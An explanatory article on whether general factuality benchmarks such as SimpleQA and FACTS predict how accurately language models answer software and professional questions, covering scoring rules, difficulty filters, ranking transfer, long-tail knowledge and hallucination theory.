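# Do general factuality benchmarks predict how reliably language models answer questions in software development and other professions?

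## What general factuality benchmarks measure, and what it means for a result to transfer

A factuality benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, used to measure how often a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) gets facts right. Factuality here means that a model's statements agree with authoritative sources. The best-known benchmarks are general, with questions about encyclopaedic knowledge such as people, places, dates and songs. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare models. But many people who rely on language models at work ask about much narrower subjects, such as how a piece of software behaves or the dose of a drug.

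Google's FACTS Parametric benchmark includes the question of who played harmonica on the theme song of the 1970s television series *The Rockford Files*. The answer is Tommy Morgan. A programmer using pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data, might ask which function joins two tables end to end now that version 2.0 has removed the `DataFrame.append` method. The answer is `pandas.concat`. Both answers are short and easy to check, and a model could give either from memory.

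Suppose a model correctly names the harmonica player and gets three quarters of a few thousand similar questions right. The programmer can probably conclude something about its answer on pandas, because a model that has retained the credits of an old detective series must have retained a great deal of text, and there is plenty of text about pandas on the web. How much the programmer can conclude is harder to say, and it depends on what is supposed to carry over from the benchmark to the other set of questions. This carrying over is usually called transfer.

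### Closed-book questions and their grades

Most general factuality benchmarks are closed-book, meaning the model has to answer from what it learned in training, without web search or supplied documents. Researchers often call this "parametric knowledge" because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The questions are short because a long answer can contain dozens of separate claims, each of which someone would have to check. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, avoided this by including only questions with a single, brief, indisputable answer. Their benchmark, which OpenAI released as SimpleQA, set the pattern for most later benchmarks.

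A second language model, the judge, receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and assigns one of three grades. One example in the SimpleQA paper asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names him and doesn't contradict the reference answer is *correct*. "Virgil van Dijk" is *incorrect*, and so is a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, because a contradiction counts even when it is hedged. "I don't know", or advice to look the match up online, is *not attempted*. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades.

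Three grades give three numbers, and people want one. The usual choice is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* not attempted, it comes to

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and leaves 40 unanswered. It is correct on 40% of all questions and 66.7% of the 60 it attempted. Its F-score is 80 / (80 + 40 + 40), or 0.50.

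The F-score is meant to give some credit for declining to answer, but it gives little. A guess raises the score, on average, whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F-score. This is because moving one question from "not attempted" to "attempted" adds 1 to the denominator whether the guess is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. Wei and colleagues, who credit the point to the computer scientist Adam Kalai, note that a model therefore always gains by guessing when it has a better than even chance of being right. For the model in the example, any chance above 25% is enough. If it guessed on all 40 of its unanswered questions with a 30% chance each time, it would expect 12 more right answers and 28 more wrong ones. Its F-score would rise to 0.52, while its false answers would rise from 20 to 48.

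A programmer who acts on the answers would not call this an improvement. The same paper offers an alternative score that gives one point for a correct answer, gives nothing for a missing one, and deducts *p* points for a wrong one. At *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct, which no model in the 2024 tests achieved. The drawback is that somebody has to choose *p*, and the right value depends on how much harm a mistake does.

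In the 2024 results, the model with the slightly better F-score gave far more false answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.4 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0. GPT-4o answered almost every question, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about a third. As a share of all questions, GPT-4o was wrong on 60.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 36.1%.

A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is commonly called a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given. It treats factuality as a separate matter, because factuality has to be judged against a standard outside the model. In one of its examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That answer is out of date but consistent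 with the training data, so it is not a hallucination in the narrower sense. The same applies to a model that recommends `DataFrame.append` because most of its training text predates pandas 2.0. Short-answer benchmarks do not distinguish such outdated answers from hallucinations, since the judge only compares the response with the reference answer.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 questions. AI trainers hired by OpenAI wrote each question, along with a reference answer and a link to a page that supports it. Each question had to have only one correct answer, so it had to ask "which city" or "which company" rather than "where". The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, but trainers could not add "as of 2023" to a question. Questions about software could meet this rule if they named the library's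 version.

The questions were deliberately difficult. While writing each one, the trainer saw responses from four OpenAI models, all versions of GPT-4 for most of the project, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. A second trainer then answered it without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question stayed in only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. Finally, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. After reviewing the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated the share of faulty questions at about 3%.

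ChatGPT sorted the finished questions by topic, and the largest group was "Science & Technology", with 858 questions, or about a fifth of the total. Politics had 709 and art 550. Published examples suggest that the science and technology group may test less technical knowledge than its name implies. One sample question in the paper is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The paper does not print its topic tag, but it probably belongs to this group because an engineers' association gives the award. Answering it requires knowing who won the prize, but no knowledge of engineering. Another question, which appears in later work on the same dataset, is about the history of science: it asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour by 1913.

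Four printed samples are too few to show what the other 850 or so questions contain, and some may well be closer to working knowledge. But the reference answers, like the samples, seem far from it. Across the whole benchmark, 32.8% of the answers are dates and 24.1% are people. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 questions, and the next most common site was fandom.com, a collection of fan-written encyclopaedias, with 410. The answer to a question about a library function's default behaviour is neither a date nor a person, and programmers don't look it up on Wikipedia.

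Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only short questions with one verifiable answer. They leave open whether a model that does well on these questions also writes long answers that are accurate throughout.

### What the successors changed

SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, and people began to look at its questions more closely. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that 119 of them asked when a Colombian municipality was founded, presumably because some trainer had found that the topic yielded many questions. The paper's revised benchmark, from Google, keeps 1,000 of the original questions.

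The team made most of the cuts to reduce repetition and balance the set. They allowed only one question per source page, which removed more than a quarter of the set, and then dropped questions that closely resembled others. They removed another 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted AI companies' use of their sites. Then they cut some questions with the most common answer types and topics, which left 1,218. They checked these against their sources and removed those that were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers, which left 1,073. Finally, they removed the easiest questions.

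They also rewrote the instructions for the judge model. Under the old rules, a number had to be right to the last significant figure, so a model that put the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 at 8,333 instead of 8,282 was marked wrong. Each question with a numeric answer now has an acceptable range. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted.

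The new benchmark is cleaner but not much closer to professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that has run the test itself, reports on its page *SimpleQA Verified* that 18% of the questions are about politics, 16% about science and technology, and 15% about art.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 55.1 on the original questions and 58.4 after the team removed the faulty questions and added the ranges. In the last step of the revision, the team discarded 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, and the F-score fell to 55.6. This step is a difficulty filter, which removes questions that chosen models already get right. It keeps a benchmark useful for telling strong models apart, but it also means that the people who made the test partly decide how high the scores are.

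A difficulty filter can also bias a benchmark against the models used for filtering. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored about four points lower, while the average over all thirteen models barely changed. GPT-4o was one of the three filter models, and the two Claude models are closely related to another. Bias from the filter seems the most likely explanation for these drops, though Haas and colleagues do not make the connection.

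FACTS Parametric, the source of the harmonica question, deals with this by filtering its questions with models other than the commercial ones it was meant to rank. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave candidate questions to five models with freely downloadable weights and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Half of the resulting 2,104 questions are public, and the other half are private so that developers cannot train on the whole set.

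SimpleQA and FACTS also differ in how their questions were chosen. SimpleQA's trainers looked for questions that GPT-4 would get wrong. FACTS started with questions that many users had shown interest in, then kept those on the least frequent topics, because popular topics are too easy. Some of the samples read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" and "cristian mijares record" (a boxer's wins and losses). Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, supplied provisional answers, and three human annotators checked each one.

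Every answer also had to appear in Wikipedia, because practically all language models train on it, so a wrong answer points to a failure of recall rather than a fact the model never saw in training. This rule makes the results easier to interpret, but it also limits the questions to what Wikipedia covers. Wikipedia has an article about pandas, but the arguments of `pandas.concat` and their default values are in the library's own documentation. The rule therefore excludes nearly all questions of that kind, even ones programmers often ask. The one sample labelled "Science" asks for the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent. A chemist might want to know that, but would look it up in a table. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the announcement of the benchmark, accurately describes the questions as "trivia style".

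### Scores in 2026, and the effect of search

Models' unaided recall has improved fast. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 55% of the questions correctly in 2025. By December of that year, Google DeepMind reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026, DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model with a comparison table that listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6%, V4 Pro at 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 46.2% and GPT-5.4 at 45.3%. Models released since then have probably raised the top score. On FACTS Parametric, the best score at the end of 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4%.

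FACTS Parametric contains only questions that five capable models had already failed to answer correctly, so a score of 76% does not mean that a model gets one fact in four wrong in everyday use. The score is useful for comparing models, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often a user will encounter errors unless we know roughly how the difficulty of the user's questions compares with that of the benchmark's.

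Some of the difference between models' scores reflects how readily they guess rather than their factual knowledge. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch reports the share of questions answered correctly, so declining a question counts the same as getting it wrong. For this reason, in August 2026 it began adding to every question an instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Among the models Epoch retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and it retired the older scores. The new scores measure factual knowledge better, but they give almost no information about whether a model will decline questions it can't answer when it hasn't been told to guess.

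Search matters far more than any of this. Haas and colleagues report that models with access to tools such as web search answer nearly every question on SimpleQA Verified correctly, which is unsurprising because every question came with web pages that contain the answer. The benchmark is therefore useful mainly for comparing models without such tools. A closed-book score doesn't describe the situation of a programmer whose assistant reads the current pandas documentation before answering, where the differences between models may be smaller or just different.

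### Four things that could carry over

A benchmark scores models, ranks them, and gives some evidence about when each model declines to answer (abstention) and what its mistakes look like. Asking whether a benchmark transfers therefore involves at least four separate questions, and the answers can differ. The table gives four invented cases in which two models, Alder and Birch, take a trivia test and a software test of 100 questions each. In each case, only one of the four kinds of result fails to carry over.

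| What fails to carry over | Model | Trivia test | Software test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Alder | 70 right, 30 wrong | 40 right, 60 wrong |
| | Birch | 50 right, 50 wrong | 20 right, 80 wrong |
| Ranking | Alder | 52 right, 48 wrong | 50 right, 50 wrong |
| | Birch | 50 right, 50 wrong | 52 right, 48 wrong |
| Abstention | Alder | 60 right, 10 wrong, 30 declined | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| | Birch | 50 right, 40 wrong, 10 declined | 50 right, 40 wrong, 10 declined |
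| Kinds of error | Alder | 60 right, 40 wrong (mostly near misses) | 60 right, 40 wrong (mostly inventions) |
| | Birch | 50 right, 50 wrong (mostly inventions) | 50 right, 50 wrong (mostly inventions) |

In the first case, both models score 30 points lower on the software test. A programmer who expected Alder to be right 70% of the time would find it right only 40% of the time, but one who used the trivia test only to choose between the two models would have chosen correctly. Because difficulty filters change the level of scores, there is little reason to expect a score to carry over, even between two tests of the same subject.

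In the second case, the ranking reverses even though each model's score moves by only two points. The trivia result is an excellent estimate of how often either model will be right about software, but it ranks the wrong model first. With scores this close, the reversal hardly matters and may not be real. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a two-point gap can appear or vanish by chance. A reversal is a concern when the gap is wide on both tests.

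**Abstention.** In the third case, each model answers the same share of questions correctly on both tests. But Alder declines 30 trivia questions and no software questions, and its false statements rise from 10 to 40. A leaderboard that reports only the share of correct answers would show no difference. Alder's F-score would partly reflect the change, falling from 0.71 to 0.60.

Refusals on the two tests are better compared by the share of questions a model declines among those it does not get right than by their number, since a model that knows less about software ought to decline more often there. On the trivia test, Alder declines 30 of the 40 questions it does not get right, or 75%. If it got only 20 software questions right, declined 60 and was wrong on 20, its score would be much lower, but the share would still be 75%. For someone who needs to know when to check an answer, it could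 matter more that this share transfers than that the score does. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that covers several professional fields, reports the remaining share, the questions a model does not get right but does not decline, as its hallucination rate.

Whether the habit carries over depends on how well a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and the SimpleQA results on this are mixed. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but accuracy was consistently well below the stated figure. When they asked the models each question 100 times, the most frequent answers were the most likely to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. Stated confidence and consistency are therefore usable signs of whether an answer is right,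 though they could be weaker for questions about library functions than for questions about boxers and municipalities.

**The kinds of error.** In the last case, the counts stay the same, but Alder makes different kinds of error on the two tests. Its wrong answers on trivia are mostly near misses, such as a date that is off by a year, while its wrong answers on software are mostly invented functions. Birch invents things on both tests, so its kind of error carries over.

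Which kind is worse depends on the field, and a trivia test is least informative on this point. An invented function name in a Python program produces an error message as soon as the program reaches that line. So does a call to `DataFrame.append` under pandas 2.0. But if a model wrongly tells a programmer that `pandas.concat` renumbers the rows of the combined table by default, the program still runs. The function actually keeps the old row labels, so two rows can end up with the same one, and the mistake may not be noticed until weeks later, when it affects someone's figures. The judge model on a short-answer benchmark would give all three answers the same mark, incorrect.

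### Putting a number on agreement between rankings

Rankings are the part of this that people most often compare across tests, and there is a standard tool for it. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two tests put the same models in the same order. One common version is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both tests agree on which of the two is better:

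tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The FACTS results provide a real example. Cheng and colleagues tested the same models on FACTS Parametric, from memory, and on FACTS Search, a separate set of questions for which every model could use the same search engine. Taking the model with the best overall FACTS result from each of four developers gives this:

| Model | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search |
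|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Of the six pairs that four models make, five are in the same order on both tests and one, Grok 4 and GPT-5, is reversed. Tau is therefore (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. This is weak evidence that the tests agree, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four models give a tau of 0.67 or more, so two unrelated tests would reach it one time in six. The reversal is also weak evidence that they disagree, because the margins of error for Grok 4 and GPT-5 overlap on both tests.

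With so few models, the result can depend on which ones are included. If Gemini 2.5 Pro replaces its successor, it ranks first of the four from memory (63.2) and last with search (63.9). Four of the six pairs then reverse order, and tau drops to −0.33. Across all fifteen models in the study, 60 of the 105 pairs keep their order and 45 reverse, which gives a tau of 0.14, close to no relation.

Some of this may come from how the search questions were made. The team used Gemini models to screen out easy questions, which probably lowered the older Gemini models' scores. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Claude 4.5 Opus is last in both columns of the table, but it trails Gemini 3 Pro by 46 points from memory and by fewer than 11 with search.

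## Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

The argument for trusting general benchmarks is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and that larger models remember more facts, presumably of every kind. A quiz on any large and varied set of facts should therefore put models in roughly the right order for software, law or medicine too, though the argument doesn't extend to their scores.

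### Scores that rise together

The evidence that benchmark scores rise together comes mostly from factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study intelligence tests. The input is a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. If the columns are strongly correlated, a single number per model, called the general factor, can reproduce most of the differences in the table. The share it reproduces is called the variance explained. Each benchmark has a loading, which measures how closely its scores follow the general factor (1 would be a perfect match).

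*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, had loadings of 0.93 and 0.92 on this factor, so a model's overall performance on the benchmarks is a good guide to how well it writes code.

But none of the ten benchmarks was a closed-book test with short factual answers, like SimpleQA. The closest was probably Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and it had the lowest loading, 0.77. The analysis connects programming with science, mathematics and reading long documents, but it does not cover trivia. One factor may also not be enough, since *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports five factors for a different set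 of scores.

In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) tested 35 Japanese, English and multilingual models on 19 benchmarks, including trivia. They used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and the first component explained 65.2% of the variance. When they repeated the analysis on the 20 models that developers had trained from scratch, the English quiz TriviaQA had a loading of 0.26 on the first component and the programming test HumanEval had 0.23. (The scale is different here: if all 19 benchmarks counted equally, each would have 0.23.) Models that did better on English trivia therefore tended to do better on programming too. This is good evidence for transfer, although HumanEval tests whether models can write short programs, not whether they know facts about software libraries.

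Results differed for quizzes about Japan, one of which, NIILC, had a loading of −0.05 in the same analysis. Across all 35 models, Japanese quizzes and translation into Japanese formed a second component, which explained 15.4% of the variance. Models' scores on this component correlated strongly with the computing power their developers had spent on Japanese text (0.78) and only weakly with the computing power spent on English text (0.16). A model could be strong in general and still know little about Japan because its developer had not trained it on much Japanese text.

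Models' results on software questions probably differ less from their results on English trivia than their results on Japanese trivia did, because most software documentation is in English and every large model developer trains on code. But these developers don't all train on the same amount of code or the same documentation.

The choice of models in these analyses is also a problem. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Almost any two benchmarks will therefore look related if the table covers several years. In Krakauer's data, the first component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. When Krakauer split a larger set of models by release date and used four benchmarks, the share was 92% for eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% for seven from the next six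 months, and 64% for four that came later, when reasoning models arrived.

Four models are far too few to establish a decline, as Krakauer acknowledges, and these benchmarks did not include a short-answer quiz. Still, someone picking a model today is choosing among models released around the same time, so a correlation that comes mainly from differences between 2020 and 2025 models doesn't help them choose.

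### Bigger models, more facts

Model size is the most obvious factor that could improve all kinds of recall together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fitted a line to results from 93 open models and found that accuracy on factual questions rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Size accounted for 91% of the variance in accuracy. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compared 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that size accounted for 79%. Llama models consistently recalled more than their size predicted, while Gemma and Qwen models recalled less.

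These differences matter because models at the top of a leaderboard probably differ in size by less than a factor of ten. On this line, a model twice as large as another scores about five points higher (16 × log₁₀ 2). A difference in training data could easily cancel that advantage in one field but not in another.

### The long tail

A model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the training documents relevant to each question. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when they had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when they had around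 10,000. The "long tail" is the many facts that only a few documents mention.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people given the background text did best on the rarest facts. Researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where many documents had been removed.

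Fields differ in how much of their subject matter is rarely written about. The pandas library is among the most widely discussed in software, while a small company's payment library may have one page of documentation. A model that is right about well-known libraries could therefore be wrong about obscure ones most of the time. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that healthcare and law also have many rare specialised terms.

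However, if the same facts are rare in every model's training data, this alone will make every model do badly on the same questions without changing which model is best. Kandpal and colleagues found that trivia that is rare in one collection of training text tends to be rare in others. They counted the documents relevant to each question in five collections, and the rank correlations between the collections' counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

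The long tail is a reason to expect different rankings in software only if model developers' training data differ more for software than these collections did for trivia, as the data did for Japan. This is plausible because model developers choose code and documentation deliberately, but it is hard to check because the leading companies don't publish their training data.

In recent models, the difficulty with rare facts seems to have shifted from storing them to recalling them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text preceding the fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without that text, using two phrasings in each direction (where Oasis played its first gig, and which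 band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four questions right.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But without extended reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the facts it had stored from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited. Calderon and colleagues warn that these results may not hold outside Wikipedia, which covers fairly prominent subjects. For example, a model may never have stored a quirk of a small software library.

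### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using a statistical argument about arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from patterns in the data. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday does not appear in the data at all. A model that has only learned to imitate its training data (a base model) will still produce birthdays for such people about as often as the source does. Nearly all of these birthdays will be wrong, because the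 model has nothing to base them on.

With *s* for the share of statements that appear once, *N* for the number of statements and *E* for the number of possible wrong answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here δ measures one kind of miscalibration (a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies), and it is normally small in a base model. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so the minimum in the example is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is close to zero.

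The same formula shows how a ranking could reverse. In another invented example, Alder's and Birch's data each contain 100 million statements of arbitrary facts in each field, and each fact has as many possible wrong answers as a birthday has. In Alder's data, 20% of the trivia statements and 10% of the software statements appear only once, compared with 15% and 25% in Birch's. The minimum error rate for Alder is then about 18% on trivia and 8% on software, and for Birch it is about 13% on trivia and 23% on software. Birch can therefore do better on trivia and Alder on software, even if the two models are the same size.

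This argument has two limits that matter for software. It covers only base models, and later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know". It also requires many possible wrong answers. The question of whether `pandas.concat` renumbers rows by default has only one wrong answer, so 2/*E* is 2 and the minimum falls below zero.

The facts must also be arbitrary. Kalai's earlier paper with Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for a base model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once in its training data, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. Software has many facts of both kinds. The name of a popular function appears in thousands of programs, and much of what the function does follows from how similar functions work.

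### What a model can work out

Some software questions can be answered by reasoning, such as how many rows `pandas.concat` returns when it stacks a three-row table on a four-row table, whereas a trivia answer such as a birth date has to be known already. A model that reasons at length before answering might therefore gain a lot on software questions but little on trivia, and a general test would then rank it too low for a programmer's purposes.

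Kalai and colleagues give an example of an error that reasoning can fix. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten separate times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one.

But reasoning also helps with trivia, which weakens this objection to transfer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on SimpleQA Verified with and without reasoning, and all three did better with it. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps showed no sign of gaining more than the others. In one experiment, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, and accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning.

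Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where recall had been weakest. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

Reasoning doesn't always help smaller models. On *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean factuality benchmark, the share of questions answered correctly was 2.5 points higher for the reasoning version of Qwen 3-8B than for the base version, but 1.1 points lower for the reasoning version of EXAONE 4.0-32B. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact the model never learned. Reasoning may still help more in software, where models can derive some answers, but the difference is probably smaller than the comparison with birth dates suggests.

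### Outdated facts and long answers

In software, the most frequent answer in the training data can be out of date, as with `DataFrame.append`. A larger model doesn't avoid this problem, because a model that retains more text may also retain more of the old advice. A smaller model could do better because its training data are more recent. SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers don't change, so its scores don't measure whether a model's knowledge is current. Law and medicine have a similar problem with amended statutes and revised guidelines.

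Many professional questions also have no single short answer. A programmer who asks how to combine two tables without losing rows needs an explanation, and an explanation that makes more claims has more chances to include a mistake. Suppose one model, Alder, gets 97% of its claims right and makes 30 claims per answer, while another, Birch, gets 95% right and makes ten. If errors are independent, about 40% of Alder's answers contain no mistake (0.97³⁰), compared with about 60% of Birch's (0.95¹⁰). A short-answer test would rank Alder first, but a programmer who can't check every claim might be better off with Birch.

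### Do the same neurons predict errors in every field?

If false answers about trivia and software have the same cause inside a model, a signal that predicts false answers about trivia should also predict them about software. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for such a signal in the activity of neurons, the small computing units in the network. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer to a quiz question will be false.

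Vaddi and Vaddi used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains. For each model and domain, they trained a simple classifier to tell wrong answers from right ones using the activity of a small set of neurons. They then tried every classifier on every domain.

They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The classifiers averaged 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. The table shows how well the classifiers trained on general knowledge did in other domains, averaged over the five models.

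| Domain | Task | Classifier trained on this domain | Classifier trained on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer quiz questions | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Identify the holding of a case | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Finance | Label the sentiment of a sentence | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Answer school science questions | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Moral judgement | Judge everyday conduct | 0.846 | 0.634 |
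| Code | Find security vulnerabilities | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. Their tasks make this hard to accept as a finding about factual knowledge. Overlooking a security hole or misreading the tone of a sentence is an error of judgement, which is different from inventing a function. The form of the answer also varies between tasks, so a classifier could fail on a new task for that reason alone. Even the classifiers trained on code did only slightly better than guessing on code, so there was little to transfer from that domain.

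The choice of neurons is also rather unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the overlap between the two sets of neurons (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged only 0.47. Different neurons therefore don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The neurons' activity is correlated with errors, but this experiment gives no evidence that it causes them.

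The study is a useful warning for anyone who wants to train an error detector on trivia and use it on other work, but it has little bearing on whether leaderboard results transfer. A probe of this kind distinguishes one model's wrong answers from its right ones. It can't show how many wrong answers there are or which of two models gives fewer. All five models could rank in the same order on trivia and on software even if every classifier failed on software.

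### Predictions that separate the two cases

Both sides can accept that scores differ between fields and that a very large new model will usually beat a small old one in every field. They disagree about models of similar size and age. If general ability and size determine recall in every field, the rank correlation between a trivia test and a software test should stay high among such models. If training data matter more, the correlation should be much lower among them than across models of widely different sizes and ages, where it should still be high.

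If training data causes the reversals, some should also involve gaps too wide to be due to chance, and the same model families should rise or fall in the rankings consistently across software tests.

Running the same model with reasoning on and off would test whether reasoning helps more with software questions than with trivia. Sceptics of transfer expect that it does, mainly when the answer can be derived, and expect no such advantage when the answer is an arbitrary name or setting. They also expect model rankings to hold up better for popular, stable libraries than for obscure or recently changed ones, where models with newer training data should move up.

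Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy depends less on how often a fact appeared in training when they receive a relevant document with the question. If rare and outdated facts are the main reason models rank differently on professional questions than on the trivia test, giving every model the right page of documentation should remove most of the difference. If the rankings still differ, the cause is more likely to be how well the models reason or how much they include in an answer.

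## Two tests of software knowledge: SimpleDevQA and CodeSimpleQA

Testing these predictions requires software questions in SimpleQA's format, with short answers and the same three grades, so that the subject is the main difference. Two research groups in China each published such a set in 2025. SimpleDevQA, led from Sun Yat-Sen University, derives its questions from real conversations with ChatGPT, while CodeSimpleQA, led from Beihang University, relies mostly on programming documentation. Several models have scores on both tests, so we can also check whether two tests of the same subject produce scores that agree.

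### What programmers ask chatbots

Before writing the questions for *SimpleDevQA*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked at what people ask for when they develop software. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. A classifier picked out 376,888 that seemed to involve software engineering, and a small Llama model narrowed these down to 103,112. The team sampled 8,786 of them, discarded the irrelevant ones and sorted the rest by hand into eight kinds of task.

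Questions about some piece of knowledge were the most common, at 39.6%, followed by requests to write code (32.3%), edit existing code (10%), debug (8.9%) and repair faulty code (6.8%). Two people labelled each conversation independently, and their agreement was high (0.908, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

These shares may be out of date. WildChat appeared in 2024, when most people still pasted code into a chat window. Coding assistants now read a project's files and change them directly, so requests to write and edit code probably make up a larger share. The study also doesn't separate professional programmers from students.

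Only 851 of the 3,098 knowledge conversations (27.5%) were about code itself, such as what a particular snippet does. The other 2,247 were about broader subjects such as system design, databases and how to set up a development environment. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of what needs testing. It leaves out general questions, such as when to use private instance methods in Java interfaces, and focuses on those programmers ask about their own code in a chat window inside their editor. Both views can be right, because an assistant in an editor has access to the project, unlike a chatbot on a web page. But a closed-book test can only cover general questions, since no model has memorised a company's private code.

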